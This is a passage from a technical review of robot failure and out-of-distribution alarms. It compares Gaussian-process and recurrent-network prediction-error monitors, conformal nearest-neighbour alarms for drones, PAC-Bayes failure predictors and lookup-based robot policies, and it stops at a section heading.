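An alarm based on prediction error can be trained on recordings of normal operation alone, whereas safety critics need examples of failure. A model learns from these recordings to predict the robot's sensor measurements, and the alarm goes off when the actual measurements differ too much from the prediction. *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Marco, Morley and Tomlin, 2023) uses an approximate Gaussian process, a memory-based model, to build such an alarm for a four-legged robot. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network to build one for a humanoid. Both alarms detected most disturbances in tests on real robots, but neither estimates the probability of a fall.

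### How a Gaussian process predicts motion

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) defines it by the property that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Once the model has stored some examples, its prediction for a new input x has

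mean = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k,

in the form that *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (2019) gives. The vector k lists the kernel scores between x and the stored examples, K contains the scores among the stored examples, y lists their outcomes, λ is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the model has stored one example, λ is 0.01 and k(x, x) is 1. The variance at a new input is then 1 − k²/1.01, where k is the kernel score between that input and the stored one. The variance is about 0.01 at the stored input, 0.75 where the score is 0.5, and 1 where the score is zero. Far from all the examples, the subtracted term is close to zero, so the variance returns to its prior value.

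The variance rises where examples are missing. Its formula does not include the outcomes y, so it stays low when something unexpected happens in a familiar situation.

Marco and colleagues use a Gaussian-process state-space model, which predicts a robot's next state from its current state and command. The state is the robot's position in the room (two numbers) and its heading, and the command is a forward speed and a turning speed. The model therefore has five inputs, and it learns a separate function for each of the three numbers in the next state.

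### Domain knowledge in the kernel

The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of examples. Marco and colleagues reduce this cost by writing each function as a weighted sum of cosine waves,

f(z) = Σ βⱼ cos(ωⱼ·z + φⱼ),

where z combines the five inputs, ωⱼ and φⱼ set the frequency and offset of wave j, and βⱼ is its weight. Each weight has a normal prior with mean mⱼ and variance vⱼ. The resulting kernel is

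k(z, z′) = Σ vⱼ cos(ωⱼ·z + φⱼ) cos(ωⱼ·z′ + φⱼ).

The method uses domain knowledge to choose the waves. A small network selects the frequencies, offsets and mean weights that best reproduce a rough model of the robot, such as a simulator, and this rough model serves as the prior prediction. With a standard kernel such as the Matérn kernel, the score depends only on the distance between two inputs, whereas with the new kernel it can also depend on where the inputs lie in the input space.

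For the real robot, Marco and colleagues fitted the waves to ten minutes of recorded walking instead of using a simulator. They fitted the weights to the same recording, so the "domain knowledge" came entirely from the training data.

The fitted model keeps the means and covariances of 1,500 weights per function and works without the recording. But its cosine waves don't die out with distance, so an input far from the data can get a high kernel score, and the variance there may not return to its prior value, which would weaken the case for using a Gaussian process here. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* uses the term "variance starvation" for models with a fixed set of such features that underestimate uncertainty away from their data. In an example in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020), a model with 2,000 random waves made visibly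 worse predictions away from its data once it had 1,000 examples. Marco and colleagues had fewer waves and about 6,000 examples. Their waves were fitted rather than random, so the problem may be smaller, but they did not test for it.

### Three-second forecasts on a Unitree Go1

The robot, a Unitree Go1, walked around a circle 3 m in diameter while motion-tracking cameras measured its position. The training data came from flat ground, at ten measurements per second. At each time step, the monitor draws 20 plausible versions of the learned functions and uses each to forecast the next 30 steps, or 3 seconds. The window moves forward with the robot, which makes this a receding-horizon test. The score, up to a constant, is

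score = average over the 20 forecasts of Σ ‖measured state − forecast state‖² / 2σ²,

where the sum covers the 30 steps and σ is the assumed measurement noise.

A long window makes small, steady errors visible. If a rope pulls the robot sideways by 1 cm per step, noise may hide the change in a single step, but after 30 steps the robot is 30 cm from its forecast position. The disadvantage is delay, because a forecast can be fully scored only 3 seconds after the model makes it.

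*Hierarchical Multi-Channel Tip-Over Prediction via Isolated Temporal Models for Planetary Rover Safety* (2026) instead bases its alarm on only the first motion-sensor reading in each forecast. Its network forecasts a sequence of readings 100 times per second, but the later ones are harder to predict, and including them caused unnecessary alarms during normal driving.

Marco and colleagues tested the Go1 with a rope that pulled on its body along part of the circle, with rocks on part of the circle, and with a person poking it with a pole. The table gives the share of time steps at which the score exceeded the alarm threshold:

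| Condition | Kernel with fitted waves | Matérn kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed walking | 1.8% | 87% |
| Rope | 66.7% | 92.5% |
| Rocks | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Poking | 79.0% | 97.3% |

The Matérn model did not work as an alarm because it could not predict undisturbed walking. In a separate test with random routes, the new kernel predicted more accurately with a quarter of the training data than the standard kernels did with all of it.

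Each disturbance affected only part of the walk, so the percentages for the disturbed walks are not detection rates. When the rope was slack, for instance, the score correctly stayed low. The false-alarm rate is probably higher than 1.8%, because that figure comes from the kind of walking the model was trained on, and apparently from the training data itself. Marco and colleagues also scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 across all four conditions before setting the threshold at 0.5, which an engineer could not do before seeing the disturbances.

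The model's variance grows away from data, but this probably contributed little to the alarm on the rocks. The model has no input for terrain, so its inputs stay familiar when the robot steps onto rocks at a familiar place and speed. This is a concept shift, and the alarm has to come from forecast error.

### A recurrent network on a Unitree G1

RAPT runs alongside a trained controller and monitors the robot's joint and body sensors 50 times per second. Munn and colleagues tested it on four tasks for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints: walking at a commanded velocity, throwing, and imitating two recorded dances. They recorded normal runs of each task in simulation. The *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark* on Hugging Face, which contains data released with the paper, has about 1.2 million training steps for walking and for each dance, or six to seven hours of motion per task.

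The network compresses the recent sensor readings into a short summary, then outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each reading. For walking, it predicts the current readings from the previous readings and action. For throwing and dancing, it reconstructs the current readings, much like the autoencoder in Richter and Roy's camera system. The choice between prediction and reconstruction changed the detection rate by only about half a percentage point on average.

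For each reading o, the score is

score = ½[(o − μ)²/σ² + ln σ²].

RAPT raises an alarm if any reading's score is more than five standard deviations above its highest value in a normal calibration run. It also raises one if the average over all readings exceeds a similar limit. For example, if a knee sensor's highest score in the calibration run was 6 and its scores had a standard deviation of 1, its limit is 11. Unlike a conformal threshold, this rule doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. Munn and colleagues chose it because they need very few false alarms across many sensors, and rare spikes in normal runs make such low rates hard to calibrate.

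Checking each reading separately matters because many faults affect only a few sensors. The walking task has 96 readings, so if one score jumps by 48, the average rises by only 0.5. Using the highest score instead of the average raised the detection rate by 14 percentage points, more than any other design choice that Munn and colleagues tested.

A wider spread of forecasts raises the score on the Go1, but greater uncertainty predicted by RAPT's network can lower its score. Suppose a measurement is 0.3 units from the mean prediction. On the Go1, the average squared distance to the forecasts is 0.10 if their standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.18 if it is 0.3. In RAPT, the same increase in the predicted standard deviation lowers the score from 2.2 to −0.7. This prevents alarms from sensors that are always noisy, but it could also hide a real error if the network predicts a large variance in an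 unfamiliar situation.

### RAPT's detection rates and false alarms

In simulation, Munn and colleagues introduced 15 kinds of disturbance, including frozen sensors, delayed commands, weak motors and pushes. They set each detector to raise false alarms in 0.5% of normal episodes and measured the share of disturbed episodes it detected. They compared RAPT with four other detectors:

- Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags readings that are quickly separated from the rest.
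- PatchAD looks for unusual patterns in short segments of the sensor signals.
- Deep SVDD maps normal readings close to a central point and measures the distance from it.
- LSTM-VAE is a recurrent autoencoder.

In simulation, every detector was combined with a range check, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. The last column shows an early test on the real robot, without the range check.

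| Detector | Walking | Throwing | Dance 102 | Gangnam dance | Real disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 34% | 24% | 42% | 38% | 7 of 24 |
| PatchAD | 16% | 14% | 17% | 16% | 10 of 24 |
| Deep SVDD | 31% | 29% | 41% | 37% | 6 of 24 |
| LSTM-VAE | 36% | 30% | 44% | 42% | 12 of 24 |
| RAPT | 74% | 72% | 67% | 75% | 16 of 24 |

RAPT detected far more disturbances than the other detectors in simulation, but it missed at least a quarter of them in every task. On the real robot, RAPT alone detected 16 of the 24 disturbed runs, the range check alone detected 15, and the two together detected 18. None of the detectors raised a false alarm, but there were only three normal runs.

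A larger test on the real robot had 63 disturbed runs and 15 normal ones, with thresholds set from three one-minute walks. RAPT detected 89% of the disturbed runs and raised a false alarm in one of the 15 normal runs (7%). With so few normal runs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 32%.

The 7% is also not directly comparable with the 0.5% in simulation, because the real runs lasted up to ten minutes, while simulated walking episodes in the released data last 20 seconds. At 0.5% per episode, a ten-minute walk would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm if the episodes were independent.

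### Data, computing cost and inputs

| | Gaussian-process monitor | RAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10 minutes of real walking | 6 to 7 simulated hours per task |
| Real data for thresholds | All test conditions | 3 minutes of normal operation |
| Inputs | 5 | 96 readings for walking, 154 for dancing |
| Computation per step | 20 forecasts of 30 steps | One network pass, 1.6 ms |
| Position measurement | External tracking cameras | Not needed |

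The Gaussian-process monitor needs about 200 times fewer training steps, but it has a much simpler task. It follows the robot's path across a room and has no information about individual joints. In the released benchmark, when RAPT was trained on a quarter of its data, its detection rate fell from 70% to 57% for walking and from 63% to 61% for the Gangnam dance.

Marco and colleagues ran their monitor on an ordinary laptop but don't report the computing time per step. Their settings imply 1,800 function evaluations per update, each a sum of 1,500 waves. Kernel comparisons can need much less computation. The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two statistics, the average of an episode's measurements and their kernel similarity to a summary of the training data. It matched or outperformed more complex detectors on standard simulated tests with about 600 times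 less computation.

Prediction errors also depend on the quality of the measurements. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested a crane monitor that combines prediction error with an estimate of changes in the crane's properties, such as motor strength. It was only 3% better than the best alternative with accurate motion tracking, but 26% better with noisy estimates from ordinary cameras. The Go1's alarm relied on accurate tracking, so its results may not carry over to a robot that has to estimate its own position outdoors.

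No study appears to have tested the Gaussian-process monitor and RAPT on the same robot or data. The closest is *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), which compares 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They recommend a detector with a single network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The detector compares each prediction error with the normal error at that point in the episode, then averages the result over the last 20 steps. A closely related version with a second network had the highest AUROC, 0.958. It took 1.7 microseconds per step, compared with 222 for an ensemble of prediction models.

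The same study found a flaw in a common way of testing such alarms, which is to compare scores from before and after a disturbance. Prediction errors often rise during an episode even if nothing goes wrong, so this test can make a detector look good when its scores only track elapsed time. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find disturbances in runs that had none. Mittag and colleagues avoid this by comparing each disturbed run with a matching undisturbed run at the same time step. In earlier work on a simulated lunar lander, this kind of comparison reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

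### Late alarms and harmless surprises

Alarms based on prediction error, such as RAPT and the Gaussian-process monitor, can warn only once the measurements begin to differ from the prediction, which on ice may not happen until the foot slips. By contrast, the kernel collision predictor on the car could evaluate an action before the car took it, and Bricarello and colleagues' network estimates slip from a camera image before the foot lands.

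There can be very little time to respond to a fault. Several recordings of real faults in the RAPT benchmark last only 1 to 22 steps (at most 0.44 seconds) because the fault destabilised the robot immediately. RAPT can trigger a controlled fall, a stable standing posture or a step backwards, whichever the operator has chosen. Munn and colleagues measured how often the alarm detected a disturbance, but they did not measure how many falls these responses prevented.

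A large prediction error also does not mean that the robot is likely to fail. During preparation for the real tests, RAPT detected badly tuned wrist motors, which was useful for debugging but did not mean that the robot was about to fall. Mittag and colleagues point out that a normal motion can also produce a large error if it is hard to predict. To convert the score into a failure probability, an engineer would need to record how often the robot fails after each level of error.

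The prediction error can also stay small as a robot moves into an unfamiliar situation, if each step still follows predictably from the last, as when a robot walks smoothly towards an open stairwell. To catch such cases, Mittag and colleagues added a measure of how unusual the current state and action are, but it brought no noticeable improvement in their tests.

The labels in these tests also differ from those of a failure predictor, because an episode counts as normal if nobody introduced a disturbance, even if the robot nearly fell. For the Gangnam dance, the highest scores among an initial set of about 300 normal episodes came from one or two near-falls. An alarm in those episodes counts as false, although a fall predictor should probably have raised one.

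### Falling back on body sensing

An alarm about the robot's camera can come earlier, because it can detect an unreliable image before the robot misplaces a foot. In Wang and colleagues' PROOF system, the four-legged Go2 can respond to such an alarm by using a gate to shut out its depth camera.

The robot can keep walking using its joint and body sensors because it has practised without vision. Training starts in simulation with a teacher controller that receives an exact map of the terrain. On ordinary terrain, the simulator hides the map with 40% probability each time the robot restarts, so the teacher learns to walk with and without it.

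A second controller then learns to copy the teacher using depth images. During training, the simulator sometimes corrupts the images for up to five seconds. While they are corrupted, the second controller has to copy what the teacher would do without the map, and the gate learns to close. A closed gate replaces all the visual features with zeros, as in the teacher's training. The gate closes when its reliability score drops below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8, so it doesn't switch rapidly between open and closed.

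In the simulated tests described earlier, the variance estimate and the gate helped most on ascending stairs, where they raised the share of segments crossed from 73% to 95%. An alarm alone would have helped little, because a robot that had not practised without the map had no working behaviour to switch to.

The gate detected 97% of corrupted time steps when the corruption was of a kind used in training, but only 76% when the images contained new patterns, such as stripes or elliptical reflections. It wrongly closed on at most 0.4% of clean time steps. The AUROC for the new patterns was 0.995, so a higher closing threshold could probably catch more of them, though with more false alarms.

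On the real Go2, Wang and colleagues tested six kinds of visual disturbance on flat ground and stairs, at three commanded speeds. The robot succeeded in 173 of 180 trials, and five of the seven failures were the motion-blur failures mentioned earlier. They did not repeat these trials without the gate, so the evidence that the gate prevents failures comes from simulation.

Body sensing is an unsafe fallback on some terrain because it detects a change in the ground only through contact or the robot's own motion. That is too late for a gap the robot has to jump, so Wang and colleagues left gaps and high platforms out of both the training without vision and the tests with corrupted images.

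## Nearest-neighbour memories in a drone's alarm and a robot arm's lookup table

A robot can also compare its current state with stored examples and react to the distance to the nearest one. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman and colleagues store states in which a person judged a drone to be unsafe, and an alarm goes off when the drone comes close to one of them. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) store camera images from successful grasps, and their robot arm repeats the motion that followed the most similar image. The arm's system also raises an alarm when the current image is far from all the stored ones, but the drone's alarm does not go off in unfamiliar states because it responds only to nearby recorded failures.

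### Distance to the nearest known failure

A person watches simulated flights and stops each one that starts to look unsafe. The state at that moment is an error state, and the alarm stores it. The score of a new state x is

s(x) = the smallest distance d(xᵢ, x) to any stored error state xᵢ,

and the alarm goes off if s(x) is at most r. With ordinary straight-line distance, the alarm region consists of balls of radius r around the stored states.

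To choose r, Feldman and colleagues measure the distance from each stored error state to its nearest neighbour among the others. They then apply the usual conformal rule, which sets r to the kth smallest of these distances, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, N is the number of stored error states and ε is the target miss rate.

Suppose a person has stopped a drone at 11.0, 11.2, 11.5, 14.0 and 14.4 m along a corridor. The distances from these points to their nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 m. For a miss rate of 20%, k = ⌈6 × 0.8⌉ = 5, so r is the fifth-smallest distance, 0.4 m. The alarm is on within r of any stopping point, which means from 10.6 to 11.9 m and from 13.6 to 14.8 m.

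Conformal prediction usually needs held-out examples, because a model tends to score its own training examples too well. Here, each stored state is compared only with the other four, so none of them is its own nearest neighbour. However, a new state has five possible neighbours, while a stored state has only four. The standard remedy is to add the new state to the set and recalculate all the stored distances, for every new state. This is unnecessary here because an extra neighbour can only shorten those distances, so leaving it out gives the same r or a larger one. The alarm therefore still misses no more failures than the target allows, and the engineer can calculate r once before the flight.

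The alarm's caution is also limited. Feldman and colleagues prove that, if no distances are tied, the alarm region contains on average at most 1 − ε + 2/(N + 1) of new error states. With 25 stored failures and ε = 20%, the region contains on average between 80% and 88% of them.

The guarantee extends from single states to whole flights because an unsafe flight ends at its error state, so an alarm there detects the failure. But the guarantee includes no lead time, since an alarm counts as a success even if it goes off only when the person would have stopped the flight. Any lead time has to come from the labels. The person can stop flights early, or an engineer can mark a state several steps before each crash.

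### Memories of failures and memories of successes

Feldman and colleagues compared this score with two alternatives. One uses only safe states and raises an alarm when the nearest is too far away. The other subtracts the squared distance to the nearest safe state from the squared distance to the nearest error state, and raises an alarm when the result is low.

In the corridor, suppose the drone has also passed safely through 12, 13 and 15 m. With the same 20% target, the memory of successes raises an alarm at 0.5 m or more from the nearest safe state, and the combined score does so at −0.16 or below. The three alarms then behave as follows:

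| Drone's position | Failures only | Successes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 m (close to both kinds of example) | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 18 m (far from all examples) | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| 5 m (far from all examples) | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Only the memory of successes raises an alarm in both unfamiliar places. The combined score depends on which kind of example is nearest, as with the normalised kernel average described for the car. It also becomes more extreme with distance, because the distances are squared. At 5 m, the score is 6² − 7² = −13, far below the threshold, although the drone has never been near there.

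In simulated flights, the combined score caused the fewest false alarms for any given target. The memory of successes did poorly because new flights often started far from the recorded safe ones. All the flights took place in one room with the same obstacles, so the test measures how well an alarm tells known dangers from known safe places, not whether it is useful somewhere new.

### Simulated and real flights

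The simulated drone used model predictive control (MPC), which plans the next 20 steps, carries out only the first action, then plans again. Its plans did not account for four pillars in the room, and it crashed in 52% of its flights. With an alarm based on 25 failures and a 20% target, it had no collisions in 50 new flights, because each flight stopped at the first alarm. In larger tests, the alarm gave fewer false alarms than neural networks and support vector machines at the same miss rate, and about as many as a random forest trained with equal weight on safe and unsafe examples.

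Stopping the drone prevents crashes but doesn't get it to its goal. Feldman and colleagues therefore added a fallback. If any of the 20 planned states lies in the alarm region, the drone steers towards the nearest recorded safe flight and follows it for a while. They compared this with other uses of the same data, with 50 flights each and a miss target of 10%:

| Controller | Flights with a collision |
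|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Fallback to recorded safe flights | 14% |
| Planner told to stay out of the alarm region | 32% |
| Planner with a smaller penalty for entering it | 30% |
| Safety critic that takes over when predicted risk is high | 50% |

The two planners that avoided the alarm region still crashed often, mostly near the corners of the pillars. Avoiding known failures pushed the drone into places where it had not failed before, so its memory of failures could not warn it about them. The fallback works better because it leads the drone back to familiar places.

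The critic predicted low risk but hardly reduced collisions. Feldman and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike its training data, where its estimates were wrong. Pessimistic training, described in the previous section on safety critics, is meant to prevent this error. The comparison also puts the critic at a disadvantage, because its original designers trained it on several hundred failures and then let it keep learning.

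If the drone crashed only when the alarm missed a failure, the fallback would have reduced the collision rate to 0.10 × 52%, or about 5%. The observed rate was higher, at 14%, but in tests with 500 flights per target, the rate roughly followed this rule.

For the real drone, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and rejected 52, for example because the drone flew through a ladder or too close to a table. The modified controller then flew the real drone 30 times between six pairs of start and goal positions. The drone flew higher over the table and went around the ladder, although its score occasionally crossed the alarm threshold. Feldman and colleagues compared these flights only with simulations of the original controller, so the evidence that the alarm prevents collisions comes from simulation.

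### When the failures change

The guarantee assumes that new failures come from the same distribution as the stored ones, but the new flights themselves may differ. For example, the guarantee still holds for a drone that starts further away but hits the same pillars in the same way.

If the failures change, the miss rate is at most

ε + (N/(N + 1)) · (2D − D²),

where D measures the difference between the old and new distributions of error states, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose N is 25 and ε is 5%. If one in ten new failures is of a kind that the data does not contain, D is 0.1 and the limit rises to 23%. If all of them are, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

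Feldman and colleagues tested this by collecting failures from only one side of the room. The more often the drone then started on the other side, the more failures the alarm missed. When the data included failures from both sides, the miss rate stayed near 5% even when the proportions changed. The alarm therefore remains reliable when known failures become more common, but not when new kinds of failure appear.

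### A guarantee for a neural network

A failure predictor that does not keep its data can also have a guarantee, as Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, showed for a drone and a robot arm. Their method uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a limit on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Training produces a probability distribution over network weights, and the robot draws a network from it at random. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

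expected error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N),

where N is the number of training environments, and KL measures how far training moved the distribution from one that the engineers fixed beforehand. With N = 10,000, δ = 1% and KL = 50, the true error is at most 5.5 percentage points above the training error.

When failures are rare, a predictor can have low overall error and still miss them. Farid and colleagues give an example in which 12.5% of runs fail and the predictor with the lowest overall error never predicts a failure. They therefore also derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms.

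The drone's failure predictor takes the four latest depth images as input. It was trained on 20,000 simulated environments, half to set the starting distribution and half for the bound. The drone crashed in 25% of environments with randomly placed obstacles and in 51% of those with extra obstacles hidden behind the visible ones. For these two settings, the bounds on the predictor's overall error were 12.8% and 15.4%, and the measured errors in simulation were 10.1% and 12.5%.

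The predictor stopped 14 of 30 flights with a real drone. Farid and colleagues repeated those 14 without the predictor, and the drone crashed in 11 of them. None of the other 16 flights ended in a crash. This is good evidence that the predictor prevented crashes, though three of its alarms were false.

The drone alarm's nearest-neighbour guarantee works with 25 failures but, like other conformal guarantees, holds only on average over possible datasets. The PAC-Bayes bound needs thousands of environments to be useful, although it holds for nearly every individual training set. Neither guarantee covers unfamiliar conditions. Farid and colleagues assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments and leave out-of-distribution environments to future work.

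### A robot arm that repeats its demonstrations

Some robot controllers may work like a memory of examples even though they are standard networks. A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of movements and removes the randomness in steps, guided by camera images. He and colleagues trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. They then measured how closely its output copied a demonstration:

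similarity = 1 − (distance to the closest demonstration) / (distance from that demonstration to the second-closest).

The similarity is 1 for an exact copy of a demonstration and 0.5 for a movement halfway between two demonstrations. If the output is on average 1 mm from the closest demonstration, and that demonstration is 40 mm from the second-closest, the similarity is 0.975.

The similarity was close to 1 when the cup was in a familiar place. When the cup was between training positions, the policy still copied one of the neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. The researchers also replaced the view from one of the two cameras with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy again nearly copied a demonstration, and it mostly repeated the same one or two movements.

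A monitor that only checked whether the arm's movements looked normal would therefore have raised no alarm, even when the image was unrelated to the task. The arm can also fail when similarity is high, for example by perfectly repeating a grasp where there is no cup.

He and colleagues limit this explanation to small datasets. With many more demonstrations, they expect that diffusion policies might begin to generalise.

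### An explicit lookup table with an alarm

If the policy acts like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should work about as well. One such table is the Action Lookup Table (ALT), which He and colleagues built. An encoder network converts two camera images and the gripper's position into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The table stores the embedding of every moment in the demonstrations. During operation, ALT finds the stored embedding most similar to the current one and continues the demonstration from that point.

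Contrastive training makes the encoder give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same image, made, for instance, by changing its colours, and different embeddings to images from other moments. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, ALT reports the input as OOD and the arm performs a safe fallback.

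ALT and the diffusion policy both succeeded in every grasp with familiar cup positions. ALT took 0.009 seconds per decision and needed 45.5 MB of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and needed 5.3 GB. A table that compared raw pixels succeeded in 63% of grasps.

He and colleagues tested the alarm on seven altered scenes, with unfamiliar objects, different lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog in place of a camera view:

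| Version of ALT | Scenes reported as OOD |
|---|---|
| Images and gripper position, threshold 0.9 | 5 of 7 |
| Images only, threshold 0.9 | 7 of 7 |
| Images only, threshold 0.75 | 2 of 7 |

The distance score can therefore flag even the cat and dog pictures, which the diffusion policy accepted like any other image. But at least five of the seven alarms at the 0.9 threshold were unnecessary, because ALT chose the correct demonstration in those five scenes. The same five scenes passed the 0.75 threshold. Adding the gripper position removed two alarms, probably because the gripper was in a familiar position even when the images were strange.

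Seven scenes are too few to estimate an error rate, and He and colleagues report that the threshold needed careful tuning. An engineer could instead calibrate the threshold on held-out successful grasps. The encoder is a standard network, so it could give an unfamiliar image an embedding close to a stored one.

### How far lookup can replace a large model

Vision-language-action (VLA) models such as OpenVLA are much larger than the diffusion policy and follow written instructions. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) tests how much of these models' performance simple lookup can reproduce. It uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, instruction wording or starting position in the same tasks.

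Their lookup policy stores about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations. It finds the 13 moments most similar to the current one, each from a different demonstration, and combines the actions that followed them. No part of it is trained on the tasks, though Grachev and colleagues tuned settings such as the number of neighbours. These are its success rates beside those of four of the nine VLA models they tested:

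| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| π₀.₅ (the best VLA model in both tests) | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| π₀-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |

The lookup policy's performance fell less under the changes than that of any of the nine models, and it did better than seven of them on LIBERO-Plus. The models' actions also stayed close to the demonstrations. For five of the eight models that could be compared this way, the actions were closer to the lookup policy's predictions than held-out demonstrations were.

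These tests favour lookup because the demonstrations cover the tasks densely and the changes in LIBERO-Plus mostly leave the required movement the same. Grachev and colleagues stress that lookup can't extrapolate beyond its memory.

The lookup policy has no alarm, and its weighting removes the information an alarm would need, which is how far the current image is from the stored ones. Each neighbour's weight is proportional to exp(−d/(T·m)), where d is its distance, m is the average distance of the retrieved neighbours, and T is a constant. If every neighbour were ten times further away, the weights would stay the same, and the policy would combine the same actions in the same proportions.

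### Better actions without a risk estimate

Keeping examples can limit or improve a robot's actions without producing any estimate of risk. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, combine the action from the nearest stored example with the output of a network:

action = e^(−λd) · a + L · (1 − e^(−λd)) · σ(network output).

Here d is the distance to the nearest stored example, a is the action in that example, λ sets how fast that action's influence fades with distance, and σ keeps the network's output between −1 and 1. With λ = 1, the stored action has a weight of 90% at a distance of 0.1 and 5% at a distance of 3. Far from the stored examples, the policy therefore relies mostly on the network, whose output is least reliable there. The car's collision predictor instead falls back on a braking rule when data is scarce.

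The formula keeps every action between −L and L. Because Sridhar and colleagues scale the recorded actions to the same range, the network can still output any normal action when it is far from the data, including a dangerous one. They also prove a limit on how much worse the policy can be than the expert it copies. Assuming the other constants multiply to 1, this limit is tighter than the trivial one for a 100-step task only if the stored action has a weight above 99% even in the most isolated state.

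Across ten manipulation and driving tasks, adding the stored examples improved each type of network tested. The quantity 1 − e^(−λd) could serve as a novelty score, but the method uses it only to mix the two actions.

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) describes DARP, a method that uses stored examples to correct an action. For each nearby example, a network receives the stored state and action, along with the difference between the stored and current states, and proposes an action. The robot usually takes the average of these proposals. On a real arm that had to screw a leg into a tabletop, DARP succeeded in 92% of 50 trials, compared with 44% for an ordinary policy trained on the same demonstrations.

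Pfeifer and colleagues examined six pairs of simulated runs in which the ordinary policy failed and DARP succeeded. When the two runs in a pair began to differ, the state was always more unusual than 99% of the training states, but its differences from its neighbours were within the normal range. DARP could handle these states because it had learned how actions change with such differences.

An alarm set at that 1% level for unusual states would have gone off in all six pairs, correctly for the ordinary policy but falsely for DARP. Whether an unfamiliar state is dangerous depends on the policy, so an engineer who improves the policy needs to recalibrate the alarm. Feldman and colleagues say future work should address how to recalibrate for a new policy without collecting all the data again.

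### What counts as close

Feldman and colleagues' guarantee holds for any measure of distance, but a poor measure causes more false alarms. They tested this with a simulated drone that had to fly through a gate using its camera. A person stopped 45 of 200 flights. The alarm compared images using 400 numbers that summarised each one. Summaries from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which images vary most, and from a kernel version of it caused fewer false alarms than those from an autoencoder or from CLIP, a large network trained on images and captions. All four methods kept the average miss rate below the target, because a poor summary leads to a larger alarm region. The guarantee applies only while new failures resemble the stored ones.

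The choice of image features matters even more for lookup policies, because they have no such calibration. With its usual ResNet-18 features, the policy from Grachev and colleagues had a 91.7% success rate on LIBERO. When it compared small images pixel by pixel instead, success fell to 57.2% overall and to zero in a group of tasks that share one scene and differ only in small objects. With DINOv2, a newer general-purpose vision network, it reached 83.4%.

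Further training can also make a representation much less useful for lookup. Lookup with image features from the VLA model π₀ succeeded in 86.9% of LIBERO episodes before the model was fine-tuned on the benchmark and in 17.9% afterwards. The fine-tuned features formed one cluster per task, so the nearest neighbours came from the right task but often from the wrong stage of it. A distance alarm based on such features might not go off when a gripper drops its object, because the features could still be close to those from other moments of the same task.

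Grachev and colleagues propose a way to find such problems before running the robot:

local action consistency = 1 − (average squared action difference among the nearest neighbours) / (average squared action difference within the task).

The value is 1 if neighbours always have the same action and 0 if their actions are no more alike than those at random moments of the task. It was 0.55 for the damaged features and between 0.76 and 0.88 for all the others. For a failure alarm, an engineer could similarly check whether neighbours tend to have the same outcome.

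Comparing states at a single moment may also give too little information. Pfeifer and colleagues add up the distances over several recent states, giving older ones less weight. DARP did worse than the ordinary policy when it had little or no history.

Every representation also discards some information. Feldman and colleagues note that comparing only a drone's position makes the alarm insensitive to changes in the drone's speed. Such an alarm would respond the same way to a slow approach to a pillar as to a fast one. For simulated driving, Sridhar and colleagues measure distance with an image encoder that is robust to changes in background and surroundings. An alarm based on that encoder might not respond to rain, which helps if the rain only changes the picture but is dangerous if the rain also makes the road slippery.

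## A safety filter that counts unfamiliar predictions as failures

Telling the drone to avoid its recorded failures pushed it into places where it had never failed before, and it often crashed there. A filter could prevent this by treating unfamiliar territory as a failure too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes such a filter, UNISafe, for robots that act on camera images. UNISafe prevented many failures that the same filter missed without this rule, but the robot also left more tasks unfinished.

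### Predicting several steps ahead

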